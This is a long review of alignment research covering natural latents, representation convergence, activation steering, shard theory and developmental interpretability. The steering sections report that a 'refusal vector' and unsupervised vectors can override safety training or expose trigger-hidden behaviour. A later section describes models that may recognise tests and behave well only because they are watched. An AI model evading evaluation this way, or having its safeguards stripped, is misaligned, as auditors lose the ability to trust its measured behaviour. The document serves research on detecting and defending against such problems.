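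They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the system with a latent, Λ, which is a variable that the agent doesn't observe directly. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent accounts for everything that connects the parts, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows the latent learns nothing about one part by looking at the other.

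Alice wants a guarantee that the value of Bob's latent determines the value of hers, whichever latent Bob uses within these assumptions. By the theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning each part alone is enough to determine it. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent.

One direction of the proof assumes that Alice's latent is redundant, so both X₁ and X₂ contain it. Because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, any information they share, including Alice's latent, must also be in Bob's.

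For the other direction, Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which gives the redundancy condition.

If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, and they differ only in how the agents label the values. The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the translation between them, and many systems have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts of the system share some quantity that each part determines with certainty, and are otherwise independent. Alice and Bob also have to divide the system into the same parts, which real minds might not do.

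### A thousand coin flips

A coin of unknown bias illustrates the conditions. After n flips of a nearly fair coin, the standard error of the estimated chance of heads is √(0.25/n), or about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 flips and 2.2 for 500. Either half of 1,000 flips therefore gives almost as good an estimate of the bias as the full set, so the bias is approximately redundant. The bias also mediates exactly between the halves, because someone who knows it can't predict the second half any better by looking at the first.

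Other summaries of the same flips satisfy one condition but not the other:

| Candidate latent | Mediation between the halves | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |
| The full record of the first half | Yes | No, since the second half doesn't reveal it |
| Which side came up more often | No, since 260 heads and 450 heads lead to different predictions | Approximately, unless the coin is nearly fair |
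| A constant, such as the number 7 | No | Yes, trivially |

The split into halves matters because redundancy has been defined in two ways. Earlier descriptions required only that an observer could recover the latent with any one part missing, and 999 flips reveal the bias nearly as well as 1,000. The 2025 theorem requires that each part alone be enough to recover the latent, and a single flip gives very little information about the bias. With two parts, the definitions coincide. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

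They measure errors in bits. The redundancy error, for example, is the average information about the latent still missing after someone sees one part. A coin's exact bias has endless decimal places, and any number of flips leaves most of them unknown, so a calculation in bits needs a coarser quantity. Their worked example uses the median, which for coin flips is the side that came up more often. Someone who considers every bias equally likely flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the majority side, and then flips it another 1,000 times.

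The second batch usually reveals which side won the first. It fails to do so mainly when the bias is within about 3 points of 50 percent, which covers about 6 percent of the possible biases. In those cases the first majority remains almost a coin toss, worth one bit, so the average missing information should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. According to the theorem, a mediator determines a redundant variable to within

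(mediation error) + 2 × (redundancy error)

which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The majority side carries one bit before anyone flips the coin, so knowing the bias removes at least 88 percent of the uncertainty about it.

Experiments need a bound like this because neither condition will hold exactly for measurements from a trained network, and a theorem about exact natural latents would not apply to them. Wentworth considered the poor handling of approximation the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics, and natural latents had largely solved it by the end of 2023. But the bound covers only errors in mediation and redundancy. The theorem still assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, which two networks trained on different data will not do.

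### From digits to an image editor

Wentworth had tried some experiments by the end of 2022. The first used a small network that classified handwritten digits. A few images that the network got wrong, or only just got right, dominated every effect he measured, and the phenomenon he was looking for mattered little.

He then studied a small network that generated images of digits from a list of input numbers. He calculated how each pixel would respond to a slight change in each input, and used a standard matrix method to find the combinations of inputs that changed the image most. When two networks trained on the same data produced roughly the same image, the ways that image could easily change were also roughly the same in both. Patches of the image that weren't next to each other depended strongly on the same few combinations of inputs, but otherwise responded to different ones.

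The second result resembles redundancy and mediation. Wentworth thought the experiment had worked quite well, but he called it rough heuristic testing and said he had not carefully derived the predictions from his theory. The experiment covered only small changes around particular images. The network's design may also have contributed to the result, since it built every patch from the same list of numbers.

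The next, far more ambitious attempt was an image editor based on a standard image-generation network, which Wentworth and Lorell worked on for three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024. They wanted to find natural latents inside the network and let users edit them. If natural latents match human concepts better than other internal variables do, editing them should feel more like directly changing the things in a picture. A user might move one person's head and leave everything else in place. Wentworth and Lorell would then use feedback from users to judge how well the theory worked and to improve it.

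They expected that moving from theory to practice would normally take many rounds of trial and new insight. To save time, they tried the easiest and crudest method at every step. They thought it probably wouldn't be enough, but hoped to learn something useful if it failed.

The editor did not work very well, and Wentworth and Lorell learned little from the failure. At the end of 2024 Wentworth wrote that they considered the project "a pretty major mistake", because it had used up those months and given them almost nothing. He thought the results were about as good as those from the digit network, but the editor needed to make precise changes, while with the digit network he had been satisfied if anything in the image moved in a natural way.

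The failure is very weak evidence against natural latents. A bad edit could mean that the network had no natural latents of the right kind, that the crude method missed them, or that natural latents don't match human concepts. Nothing in the project distinguished between these explanations. Wentworth and Lorell had taken the quickest route at every step, so the method could easily have been the cause. Measuring the theorem's two conditions would have given more information than testing whether a product worked.

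They mostly returned to theory. In 2024 they produced a version of natural latents for an idealised learner that considers every possible program, and worked on the meaning of words and the structure of human values. They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, hoping for a simulator that would automatically identify which large-scale quantities to track, but this produced nothing notable. At the end of the year they were working on another project with an image-generating network, but they reported no results from it in the following year's update.

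### Images or language

Most interpretability researchers study language models, which Wentworth thinks is a mistake. He is less interested in networks themselves than in the patterns in the physical world that they learn to represent, and he cares whether an AI kills people, not whether it writes about killing them. Text is already a high-level human description of the world, so a researcher who finds a statistical relationship between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model still has much more work to do to say what it implies about actual humans and dogs. In an image network, the researcher has to work up from pixels and so learns how lower-level patterns make up a dog.

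Several researchers disagreed in the discussion that followed. One pointed out that a picture is a grid of coloured dots taken from a particular angle in particular light, while text is already largely abstracted. Wentworth answered that this process of abstraction is one of the main things interpretability researchers need to understand. A second researcher argued that questions about how networks learn, such as why they develop separate modules, probably have similar answers for images and text. A third reported that interpretability methods often work better on larger and more capable language models, though another participant doubted this.

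Wentworth's preference makes sense for his own question, because his theory is about variables that connect separate parts of the physical world, and distant patches of a photograph are an obvious example of such parts. It is less persuasive as advice to the whole field, because researchers can study how networks compute without first settling how those computations relate to things in the world, such as dogs.

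One participant worried more generally that most of the difficulty might lie in getting good results from deep learning, and that more theorems about other systems would not help much with that. Wentworth himself had written two years earlier that if theory advanced faster than expected while practice lagged, the theory might be losing touch with reality. He replied that closing the gap between theory and practice had been about as hard as he expected. He worried more that findings about today's networks would not apply to later ones, in which case evidence from other systems would be more valuable.

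By then he had also largely given up hope that alignment research would soon settle on a common framework that would allow many people to contribute. He expected to rely on a smaller group for narrower projects and to do more of the work with Lorell. He estimated that working with Lorell had made him about three times as productive, and that they needed roughly another threefold improvement to be on track.

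### A new foothold in 2025

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell continued to publish on natural latents but shifted their main effort to finding the next piece of theory. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes that search as "wide open, very exploratory" and divides it into two approaches, one starting from the physical world and the other from minds.

Natural latents capture the information that two distant parts of a system share, but not how a mind should represent it. They may also identify the variables in a high-level law, such as the pressure and temperature in a gas law, without giving the law itself. Even someone who knows all the high-level variables can't generate a realistic small region of the system, because the region's details also depend on what lies just across its boundary.

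The second approach would train different networks on images or video of physical systems, study how each network represents those systems, and look for what the networks have in common. Ideally, researchers would learn how a network stores the structure of its environment without first knowing what that structure is, and could then read the structure off trained networks. Wentworth and Lorell expect this to require singular learning theory or something like it, but they know of nothing that answers the central question.

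### How to test for a natural latent

A more direct experiment is possible without a new theory. When a reader asked how to find the natural latents in a language model such as Llama, Wentworth suggested using any method to find a candidate signal inside the network, then checking whether it satisfies the two conditions.

Suppose the network processes photographs of bicycles, and one combination of its activations seems to follow the colour of the frame. The test might go as follows:

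1. Choose two patches of the photograph that each show part of the frame but don't touch.
2. Try to predict the signal from each patch alone. The uncertainty that remains is the redundancy error.
3. Group photographs in which the signal has the same value, and check whether one patch still helps to predict the other. If it does, the signal doesn't fully mediate between them.
4. Compare the errors with the total information in the signal. If the signal carries one bit and the theorem's bound is two bits, the theorem guarantees nothing.
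5. Find a mediator between the same patches in a second network, and check whether it determines the signal from the first, as the theorem predicts.

Colour would probably pass the second step and fail the third, since two patches of a frame also share lighting and camera quality. The natural latent, if there is one, would have to include everything the patches have in common. A researcher would have to add to the candidate until the patches became independent given it, without adding anything that can be learned from only one of them.

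The measurements are also hard to make because both steps depend on how well another model can predict a patch or a signal. A weak predictor may fail to recover a signal that is there, which makes a redundant variable look as if it isn't redundant. It may also miss a remaining connection between the patches, which lets a poor mediator pass. Another reader asked whether the checks should use samples of data or the network's mechanism, since a statistical check may not hold up when someone deliberately looks for exceptions. Wentworth said this was still a big open question.

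As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full test of this kind on a trained network. Wentworth's digit experiment comes closest, but it measured responses to small changes and did not calculate either error. A sensible first step would be to train a network in an artificial environment with known natural latents and see whether it learns them. Wentworth has mentioned this as one use of his mathematics.

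### Which similarities survive correction

Far more people have studied whether separately trained networks represent things in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that different networks largely converge on common representations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also lists shared representations as one sign that such a theory is emerging.

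How much convergence researchers find depends on what they measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with 1,024 pictures and their captions. They gave the pictures to 17 vision models and the captions to 12 language models, making 204 pairs. One kind of measure takes the ten pictures nearest to a given picture in the vision model and counts how many of their captions are among the ten nearest to that picture's caption in the language model. By chance, the overlap would be about 1 percent. Other measures compare the overall arrangement of all 1,024 items.

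Larger models can get higher similarity scores without any real similarity, for two reasons. They represent each item with more numbers, and when there are many numbers relative to items, even unrelated data look similar on the overall measures. They also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and comparing more pairs raises the best score by chance.

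Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and finding the best match again each time. They then counted only the part of the real score above roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. This correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used overall measure, but left it near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. More capable language models were therefore more similar to the vision models in which items they placed close together, but there was little evidence that the same held for the overall arrangement, or even for the distances between neighbours.

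*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison mixed up two differences between the measures. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on them. The paper introduced a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into one network, then counts the links that two models share. Similarity on this measure also rose with the models' size, and after the same correction all 204 pairs were more similar than chance would explain.

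The scores fell when You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match. At a setting where a 10 percent difference in length cuts a link's contribution by about 63 percent, the local score kept 39 percent of its value and the global score 35 percent. Some fall was inevitable because the stricter measure can only lower the scores. The advantage of larger models also shrank on both the local and global scores as the requirement became stricter, which is better evidence than the fall itself.

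Their global measure overlaps with the local one more than its name suggests. The shortest set of links always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of the 1,023 links. This overlap probably helps explain why the two measures ranked the pairs of models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. The evidence that models agree more about relationships than about distances is stronger than the evidence that this agreement is global.

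None of these measures tests for natural latents. Two networks can score high because they organise their inputs similarly, even if no single variable in either network satisfies mediation or redundancy. A low score would not count against the theorem either, because the theorem guarantees only that one latent could be worked out from the other, and two networks could store the same information with entirely different distances and neighbours. The results do bear on the broader hypothesis that minds converge, but the networks in these studies learned from photographs and text that people produced. Critics argue that the networks may have converged on the human-scale world as people record it, and that a mind with other senses and data might not converge on the same thing.

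Related theory also suggests that convergence needs special conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks whether two models of an environment must have similar structures if their predictions differ slightly, a case not covered by Alice and Bob's exact agreement. The models take in actions, update a hidden state and predict observations. Unrestricted models can differ in structure even when their predictions are identical. The smallest possible models of a certain linear type must have similar structures, with a mismatch that grows in proportion to the difference in predictions. A similar result holds for models whose next state is fully determined by the last state, action and observation. These results apply to real networks only if the networks contain such models, and Cifuentes knew of no experiment that had found the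 linear type in one.

### Objections to the hypothesis

One critic of natural abstractions described a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white border around a black centre. If both have limited memory, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "centre". Their different goals lead them to different concepts, even though they see the same grid through the same senses. The critic gave similar examples of minds with different senses or computing power, and concluded that minds share abstractions mostly because the minds are alike.

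Wentworth replied that the hypothesis concerns the full set of abstractions that suit an environment. A narrow or weak agent may use only some of them, and agents with similar senses and goals will tend to use the same ones. A fully general agent would need almost all of them at some point. He still expects the set to be discrete rather than a continuous range of possible concepts.

This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since two agents that use different concepts may just have picked different items from the set. The natural-latent theorem avoids this problem because it specifies exactly which variables qualify, but it explains little about the game. If the squares start out random, no part of the grid contains information about another, and the only natural latent is a constant. The players' concepts come entirely from their goals. So if many important human concepts are like "border"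 and "centre", natural latents will not account for them.

One reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that concepts such as love and humour may be natural for humans because of how human minds work, and that an AI with a different kind of mind might not form them. The reader also thought Wentworth and Lorell had generalised too quickly from a few examples and had treated very different things as natural latents, such as a particular object and the category it belongs to. Another reader compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

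That reader also doubted that anyone could redirect a mind's search even after finding the right concept, because values are spread throughout a mind and hard to separate from its habits and beliefs. Someone else replied that people can easily work out what they would do if they had different goals, which suggests that the ability to plan is at least partly separate from the goals it serves. The first reader accepted this for ten-minute tasks but not for a lifetime's work.

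## Activation steering after shard theory, 2023–2026

Turner's team needed only two prompts and a few minutes to make each of its GPT-2-XL vectors, and other groups soon took up the method. According to Turner, it inspired dozens of papers in 2023 and 2024. Much of this work was about how to find better vectors, a practical problem that shard theory doesn't address.

### Averages, trained vectors and dictionaries

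A vector made from one pair of prompts contains every difference between them, including accidents of wording. In 2023 Nina Panickssery and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging. They collected many questions, each with one answer that showed the desired behaviour and one that didn't, and calculated

v = (mean activations on the desired answers) − (mean activations on the other answers)

Differences that appear in only a few pairs mostly cancel out. If a behaviour has no obvious opposite, researchers can instead subtract the average activations over a related collection of text. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal vector", the difference between a model's average activations when it refuses a request and when it doesn't. Adding the vector made the model refuse much more often, and removing it had the opposite effect. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can therefore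 undo some of its safety training.

A second approach trains the vector without changing the model's weights. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) uses pairs of better and worse answers, and adjusts the vector until adding it makes the better answer more likely and subtracting it makes the worse one more likely. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, this raised a small Llama 2 model's score by about 15 percentage points, while averaging raised it by about 3.

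Both approaches need examples of the behaviour, which researchers may not have. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* considers a model that behaves well on most inputs and harmfully on a few that nobody has identified. Researchers can't build a large contrasting dataset for such a model, so they would have to train a vector on a single example and hope it works on other inputs.

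Andrew Mack, who worked under Turner at MATS, trained steering vectors without using examples of a behaviour or specifying what the model should do. He trained vectors in an early layer to change the activations in later layers as much as possible, then looked at how the model behaved. Some vectors overrode safety training, and others brought out behaviour that researchers had hidden behind a trigger.

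Another of Turner's trainees built on this method in the summer of 2024 in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*. Orthogonal vectors are at right angles to one another, so none contains any part of another, yet all of these had very similar effects. This is hard to reconcile with the simple picture that a model stores each concept along a single direction. One reader worked out why averaging the vectors doesn't reveal a common core. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is about 7 when n is 8, and even the individual vectors stopped working when shortened to 7.

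A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a very large dictionary of vectors in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few of these vectors. A language model labels each vector, so researchers can look one up and steer with it. In 2024 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to make "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge even when it was irrelevant.

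### AxBench

With so many methods in use, researchers needed a common test. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with the two usual ways of controlling a language model, prompting and fine-tuning (further training).

They took 500 concepts from the labels of a published set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary responses. They trained most of the methods on this data, at two layers in each of two models, one with 2 billion weights and one with 9 billion.

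To test steering, they had the model answer ten everyday instructions for each concept while they steered it towards that concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with a zero on any score gets zero overall, so a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the question gets zero. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each vector, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and reported the results on the other half. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, which the researchers put before each instruction.

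They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering the smaller model (0–2) | Steering the larger model (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |
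| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | Not tested | 0.68 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own steering method | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The steering scores are averages over the two layers. Prompting did better than every steering method, and its score rose by half on the larger model while the steering scores barely changed. The simple difference of averages did better than the sparse autoencoders, which took far more compute to train. ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it, came closest to the baselines.

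Wu and colleagues found that the linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering with it. A direction can therefore carry reliable information about a concept and still give little control over what the model writes. When they used labelled data to choose the autoencoder dictionary entry that best detected each concept, detection improved a great deal, but steering got slightly worse.

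The gap between steering and fine-tuning is less clear than it looks in the table. LoReFT counts as fine-tuning here, but it trains a small edit to the model's activations, and Turner considers it partly inspired by steering. The autoencoders' poor results may also be partly due to their automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

A more basic objection is that AxBench tests for behavior that is easy to get by prompting. A cooperative model will mention a bridge if asked, but safety researchers are more interested in models that may not cooperate. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues for steering on these grounds, because a deceptive model might ignore a request to be honest, whereas an edit to its activations doesn't depend on its cooperation. AxBench includes no deceptive models, so its results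 neither support nor undermine this argument.

AxBench made it much easier for outsiders to contribute. Wu and colleagues released their data, including training examples for 16,000 concepts, and anyone with a new method could compare its score with the existing ones. No comparable benchmark existed for shard theory's claim that reinforcement forms values.

### Turner's trial on Gemini

A vector can also work on average but fail on particular inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a vector's effect varied greatly across inputs. Many vectors still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, but for some concepts, reasonable changes made them fail.

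Turner, who had joined Google DeepMind in 2023, ran into a different kind of unreliability there. He and a colleague, Mark Kurzeja, tested whether steering could make Gemini 1.5 more truthful. Averaging had worked well on Gemini 1.0 but didn't seem to transfer to the new models, so they trained vectors on better and worse answers to 256 TruthfulQA questions. The early results were so good that they hoped for large gains from very little data, but then Google updated the model.

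| Measure | First version of Gemini 1.5 | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Vector trained on 256 questions | 16 points higher | 17.6 points higher, at 92.6% |
| The same 256 questions placed in the prompt | 4 points higher, at 78.8% | 95% |
| Light fine-tuning on the same questions | 17.8 points higher | At least 95% |
| Vector trained on one question | Over 10 points higher | No significant gain |
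| Steered answers in the model's own words | Preferred 56.6% of the time | Slightly worse than unsteered |
| Choice of a client inside Google | Steering | Prompting |

The vector trained on 256 questions improved performance about as much as before, but it lost its advantage because the model's second version was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. The first version had been unusually bad at this, and Turner and Kurzeja wrote that they could have saved a lot of time by noticing it earlier.

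Some of the early success came from a labelling error. One vector had seemed to help Gemini recognise made-up answers, raising its score on one test from 25 to 56 percent, but the researchers later found that the labels for every question were reversed. They also came to doubt TruthfulQA, since a vector could have raised the score by teaching the model simple patterns in the multiple-choice questions. They called the outcome "largely negative" and ended the project, though they remained interested in vectors that act only when a particular condition is met.

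The trial and AxBench largely agree on how well steering works as a way to get better answers from a cooperative model. Prompts work better as models improve at following them, but that improvement does not help fixed vectors.

### Curved paths and changes in length

Adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line. In 2026 *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, described a case in which a straight line goes the wrong way. Goodfire asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. The activations for the seven days formed a rough circle, with the days in order.

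To steer the model from Monday to Friday, the researchers fitted a curve through the seven groups of activations and moved the activations along it. The model's answer shifted smoothly to Tuesday, then Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, the model gave some probability to words that weren't days, because the line passes far from any day. If the days were evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Friday would be only 22 percent of the way from the centre to the edge.

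Goodfire also worked in the opposite direction. Without using the curve they had fitted, the researchers looked for edits that would make the model's answers pass through the days in order, and the edits they found traced a similar curve. This is better evidence that the circle affects the model's answers than the first result was. The company found comparable structure for months, letters and ages, which all have an obvious order. Researchers who want to steer honesty this way would first have to find the shape of the model's representation of it.

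Adding a vector usually changes both the direction of the activations and their length. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, separated the two by changing only the length. At each chosen place in the network, they replaced the activations h with

h′ = h(1 + βα)

where α is one trained number for that place and β sets the overall strength. The edit can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model has already computed there, but it can't introduce a new direction. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL, editing one place per token in each of the 48 layers takes 912 trained numbers. Steering vectors at the same places would take 1,459,200.

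On two artificial tasks, scaling did about as well as trained steering vectors. In one, the prompt stated that the capital of Germany was Paris and then asked for the capital, and the edit had to switch the model's answer between Paris and Berlin. The steering vectors fitted the training prompts better but lost more of their effect on new ones. Training the vectors several times produced different directions each time, while the changes in length were more consistent. As with the 800 coding vectors, finding a direction that works is weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

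By 2026, groups with no connection to Turner were producing new methods. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the major machine learning conference ICLR, came from Zhejiang University, the Chinese company Ant Group and several other institutions. *MidSteer*, published in May 2026, replaces one concept with another in language and image models, using a formula designed to disturb unrelated parts of the activations as little as possible. It reportedly outperforms earlier methods of steering and erasing concepts. A new method can improve on those and still do worse than a well-written prompt, and readers in 2026 forum discussions still cited AxBench on that point.

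### Models that recognise a test

Safety researchers at AI companies have found uses for steering where prompting is a weaker alternative. Anthropic applied the averaging method to character traits such as flattery, producing "persona vectors". Developers can measure how strongly a trait's vector is present to check whether a model is drifting towards that trait, or they can steer the model away from it.

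Steering may also help auditors test models that recognise when they are being tested, and that might behave well only for that reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, reported that test recognition complicated its evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In February 2026 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6's low rate of deception was partly due to the model recognising the tests. Telling a model that it isn't in a test may just make it more likely to infer that it is in one. Instead, auditors can look for directions that are active when the model recognises a test, suppress them, and check whether its behaviour gets worse.

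If the steered model behaves badly, steering may have removed its awareness of the test or damaged the model. Steering with random vectors of the same length helps distinguish between these explanations, as it did in the maze experiments. If the model still behaves well, steering may have failed to remove the awareness.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an essay from early 2026, argues that nobody should rely on activation steering for long. It compares a steering vector to an intrusive thought, which a capable mind can notice and ignore. To test the idea, the author had Claude run an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models, which come in several sizes. The models had to say what type of bird a caracara is, and the right answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. Convincing a model that a caracara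 is an owl stands in for convincing it that a test is real.

At each strength, the experiment measured how often the model mentioned owls and how well it answered five simple programming questions. Steering is useful only in the range of strengths that produce the false answer and leave the model's other abilities intact. The smaller models had such a range, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the false answer. Two more questions, tried only on the three smallest models, showed the same trend.

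Several readers thought this was too little evidence. The experiment used the simplest kind of vector, and one reader recommended editing more layers. The author agreed that a well-known fact is probably harder to override than a vague suspicion of being in a test, and suspected that larger models just store facts in more places. One reader suggested that larger models have more complicated curved structure, so a straight-line edit pushes their activations further from anything the model normally produces. If so, Goodfire's method might help. Another reader had tested his own method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion weights and saw no clear decline with size.

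The author replied that steering would then depend on researchers continually finding better methods as models grow. That is weaker than having a method that lasts, but many groups can share the work.

### Shard theory after 2023

Research on the theory itself slowed as research on steering grew. Pope gave Filan (2023) a long interview about the theory in June 2023, a month after the GPT-2-XL results. Of the 54 forum posts listed on the *Shard Theory* topic page in January 2026, only nine dated from 2024 or later. One of the nine advertised Turner's mentoring, and another, from September 2024, reported Alejandro Aristizabal's experiments on context-dependent decisions in reinforcement-learning agents. A June 2024 essay on whether shard theory is true for humans found that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning. The essay's main criticism was that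 the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make what people learn less tied to particular situations.

Turner wrote in October 2024 that he still thought shard theory was broadly correct, but he wished he had stated its claims one by one so that they would have been easier to criticise. He also thought it fitted chatbots less naturally than agents, because a chatbot's shards were harder to identify than those of a person or the maze network.

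Turner had stopped working on shard theory at the end of 2022, partly because he was tired of arguing about it online. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had advised him to do something other people didn't know how to do, then tell them that shard theory had made it possible. Turner's steering vectors were the result. Critch's approach may be good for getting attention, but it is a poor way to test a theory.

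Turner also admitted that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. One critic thought shard theorists had neglected the most interesting question, how a collection of shards turns into a rational agent. A person's concern for the people around them can develop into a general moral theory that overrides other concerns. Turner replied that he wasn't ignoring the question and had written about it once in some detail. The question matters for alignment because an AI with some shards that care about people might be safe while all its shards compete, but dangerous if one of the others came to dominate. Steering a chatbot towards a topic provides no evidence about which will happen.

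*Team Shard*, the MATS page for Turner's training stream, still offers newcomers a chance to help formalize shard theory, listed after the discovery of new techniques. It describes steering vectors as "a small research subfield of their own". Gradient routing, one of the stream's new techniques, controls which parts of a network each training example can change, so developers can decide in advance where a capability will be stored. This gives them some of the separation that shard theory predicted training would produce by itself. Turner's later work at Google DeepMind also used activations in training. He and his colleagues trained models to have the same activations on a prompt with or without an irrelevant addition, such as a hint about which answer the user prefers.

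### Separable values or convenient directions

MATS credits shard theory with helping to "unlock" steering vectors. The refusal vector is probably the best case for a stronger claim, because a supporter of shard theory could reasonably call refusal a shard. Refusing harmful requests is closer to a value than talking about weddings is. Developers train models to refuse, often with rewards, and harmful requests trigger the behavior. Arditi's team could increase or reduce refusal with one vector.

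But a much weaker assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, predicts the same result. It holds that networks represent concepts along directions in their activations. Wu and colleagues say it underlies much of this research and trace it to work on word arithmetic from 2013. The hypothesis covers topics, facts and sentiment as well as refusal, whether a network learned them from rewards or from predicting text. Wu and colleagues and *MidSteer* cite Turner's team for the technique, but neither relies on his account of how values form.

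The linear hypothesis also has problems. The circular representation of weekdays doesn't fit along a single line, and hundreds of unrelated directions can each make a model write code, so a concept need not have a single direction. But these findings don't support shard theory either. It doesn't require values to lie along straight lines, because Turner describes shards as circuits that influence decisions, and a circuit could be spread over many directions or follow a curve. The success or failure of linear steering is therefore only weak evidence for or against shard theory.

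A real test of shard theory would have to vary the rewards. Researchers could train several agents in the same environment with different reward histories, and predict in advance which influences each agent would develop and which situations would activate them. They could then use steering to measure each influence separately, and compare their predictions with those of someone who assumed each agent had a single goal. The maze project started on this with networks that other researchers had already trained, but its successors mostly steered language models, whose training history is too large and mixed for anyone to make such predictions.

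## Developmental interpretability on larger models, 2024–2026

By the end of 2024, Timaeus and its collaborators could estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a small language model or of a single attention head, but each estimate described the network on one fixed dataset. They then began to ask how the network would change if the data changed, and by 2026 they were choosing training data to produce a particular internal structure.

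### Responses to a small change in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed susceptibility from physics, where it measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. In their version, the field is a slight change in the training data, such as a little more code or legal text. The response is a change in a quantity φ that depends on the network's weights. For an attention head, φ is how much the loss rises when that head's weights vary and the network's other weights stay fixed. Its average over nearby weights is related to the head's LLC, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the LLC changes with the data.

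Retraining the network on every altered dataset would take far too long. Baker and colleagues instead use the formula

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where χ is the susceptibility, ℓ is the loss on the example that gets more weight, and L is the average loss on the original data. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The researchers estimate it with the same noisy sampling of nearby weights that they use for the LLC.

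The formula works because giving an example more weight makes parameter settings that do badly on it less probable. Suppose the sampler visits only two settings, equally often. In the first, φ is 1 and the loss on the example is 0.5 above average. In the second, φ is 3 and the loss is 0.5 below average. The covariance is −0.5, so χ is 0.5. Adding weight to the example makes the second setting more probable, which raises the average of φ, as expected from the positive χ. The prediction is exact only for infinitesimal changes in the example's weight.

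The researchers can roughly interpret the sign of χ for a single head after subtracting the head's average response. If χ is negative, changes to the head that damage the model overall also make the example's next word less likely, which suggests that the head helps predict that word. If χ is positive, the head probably hinders that prediction.

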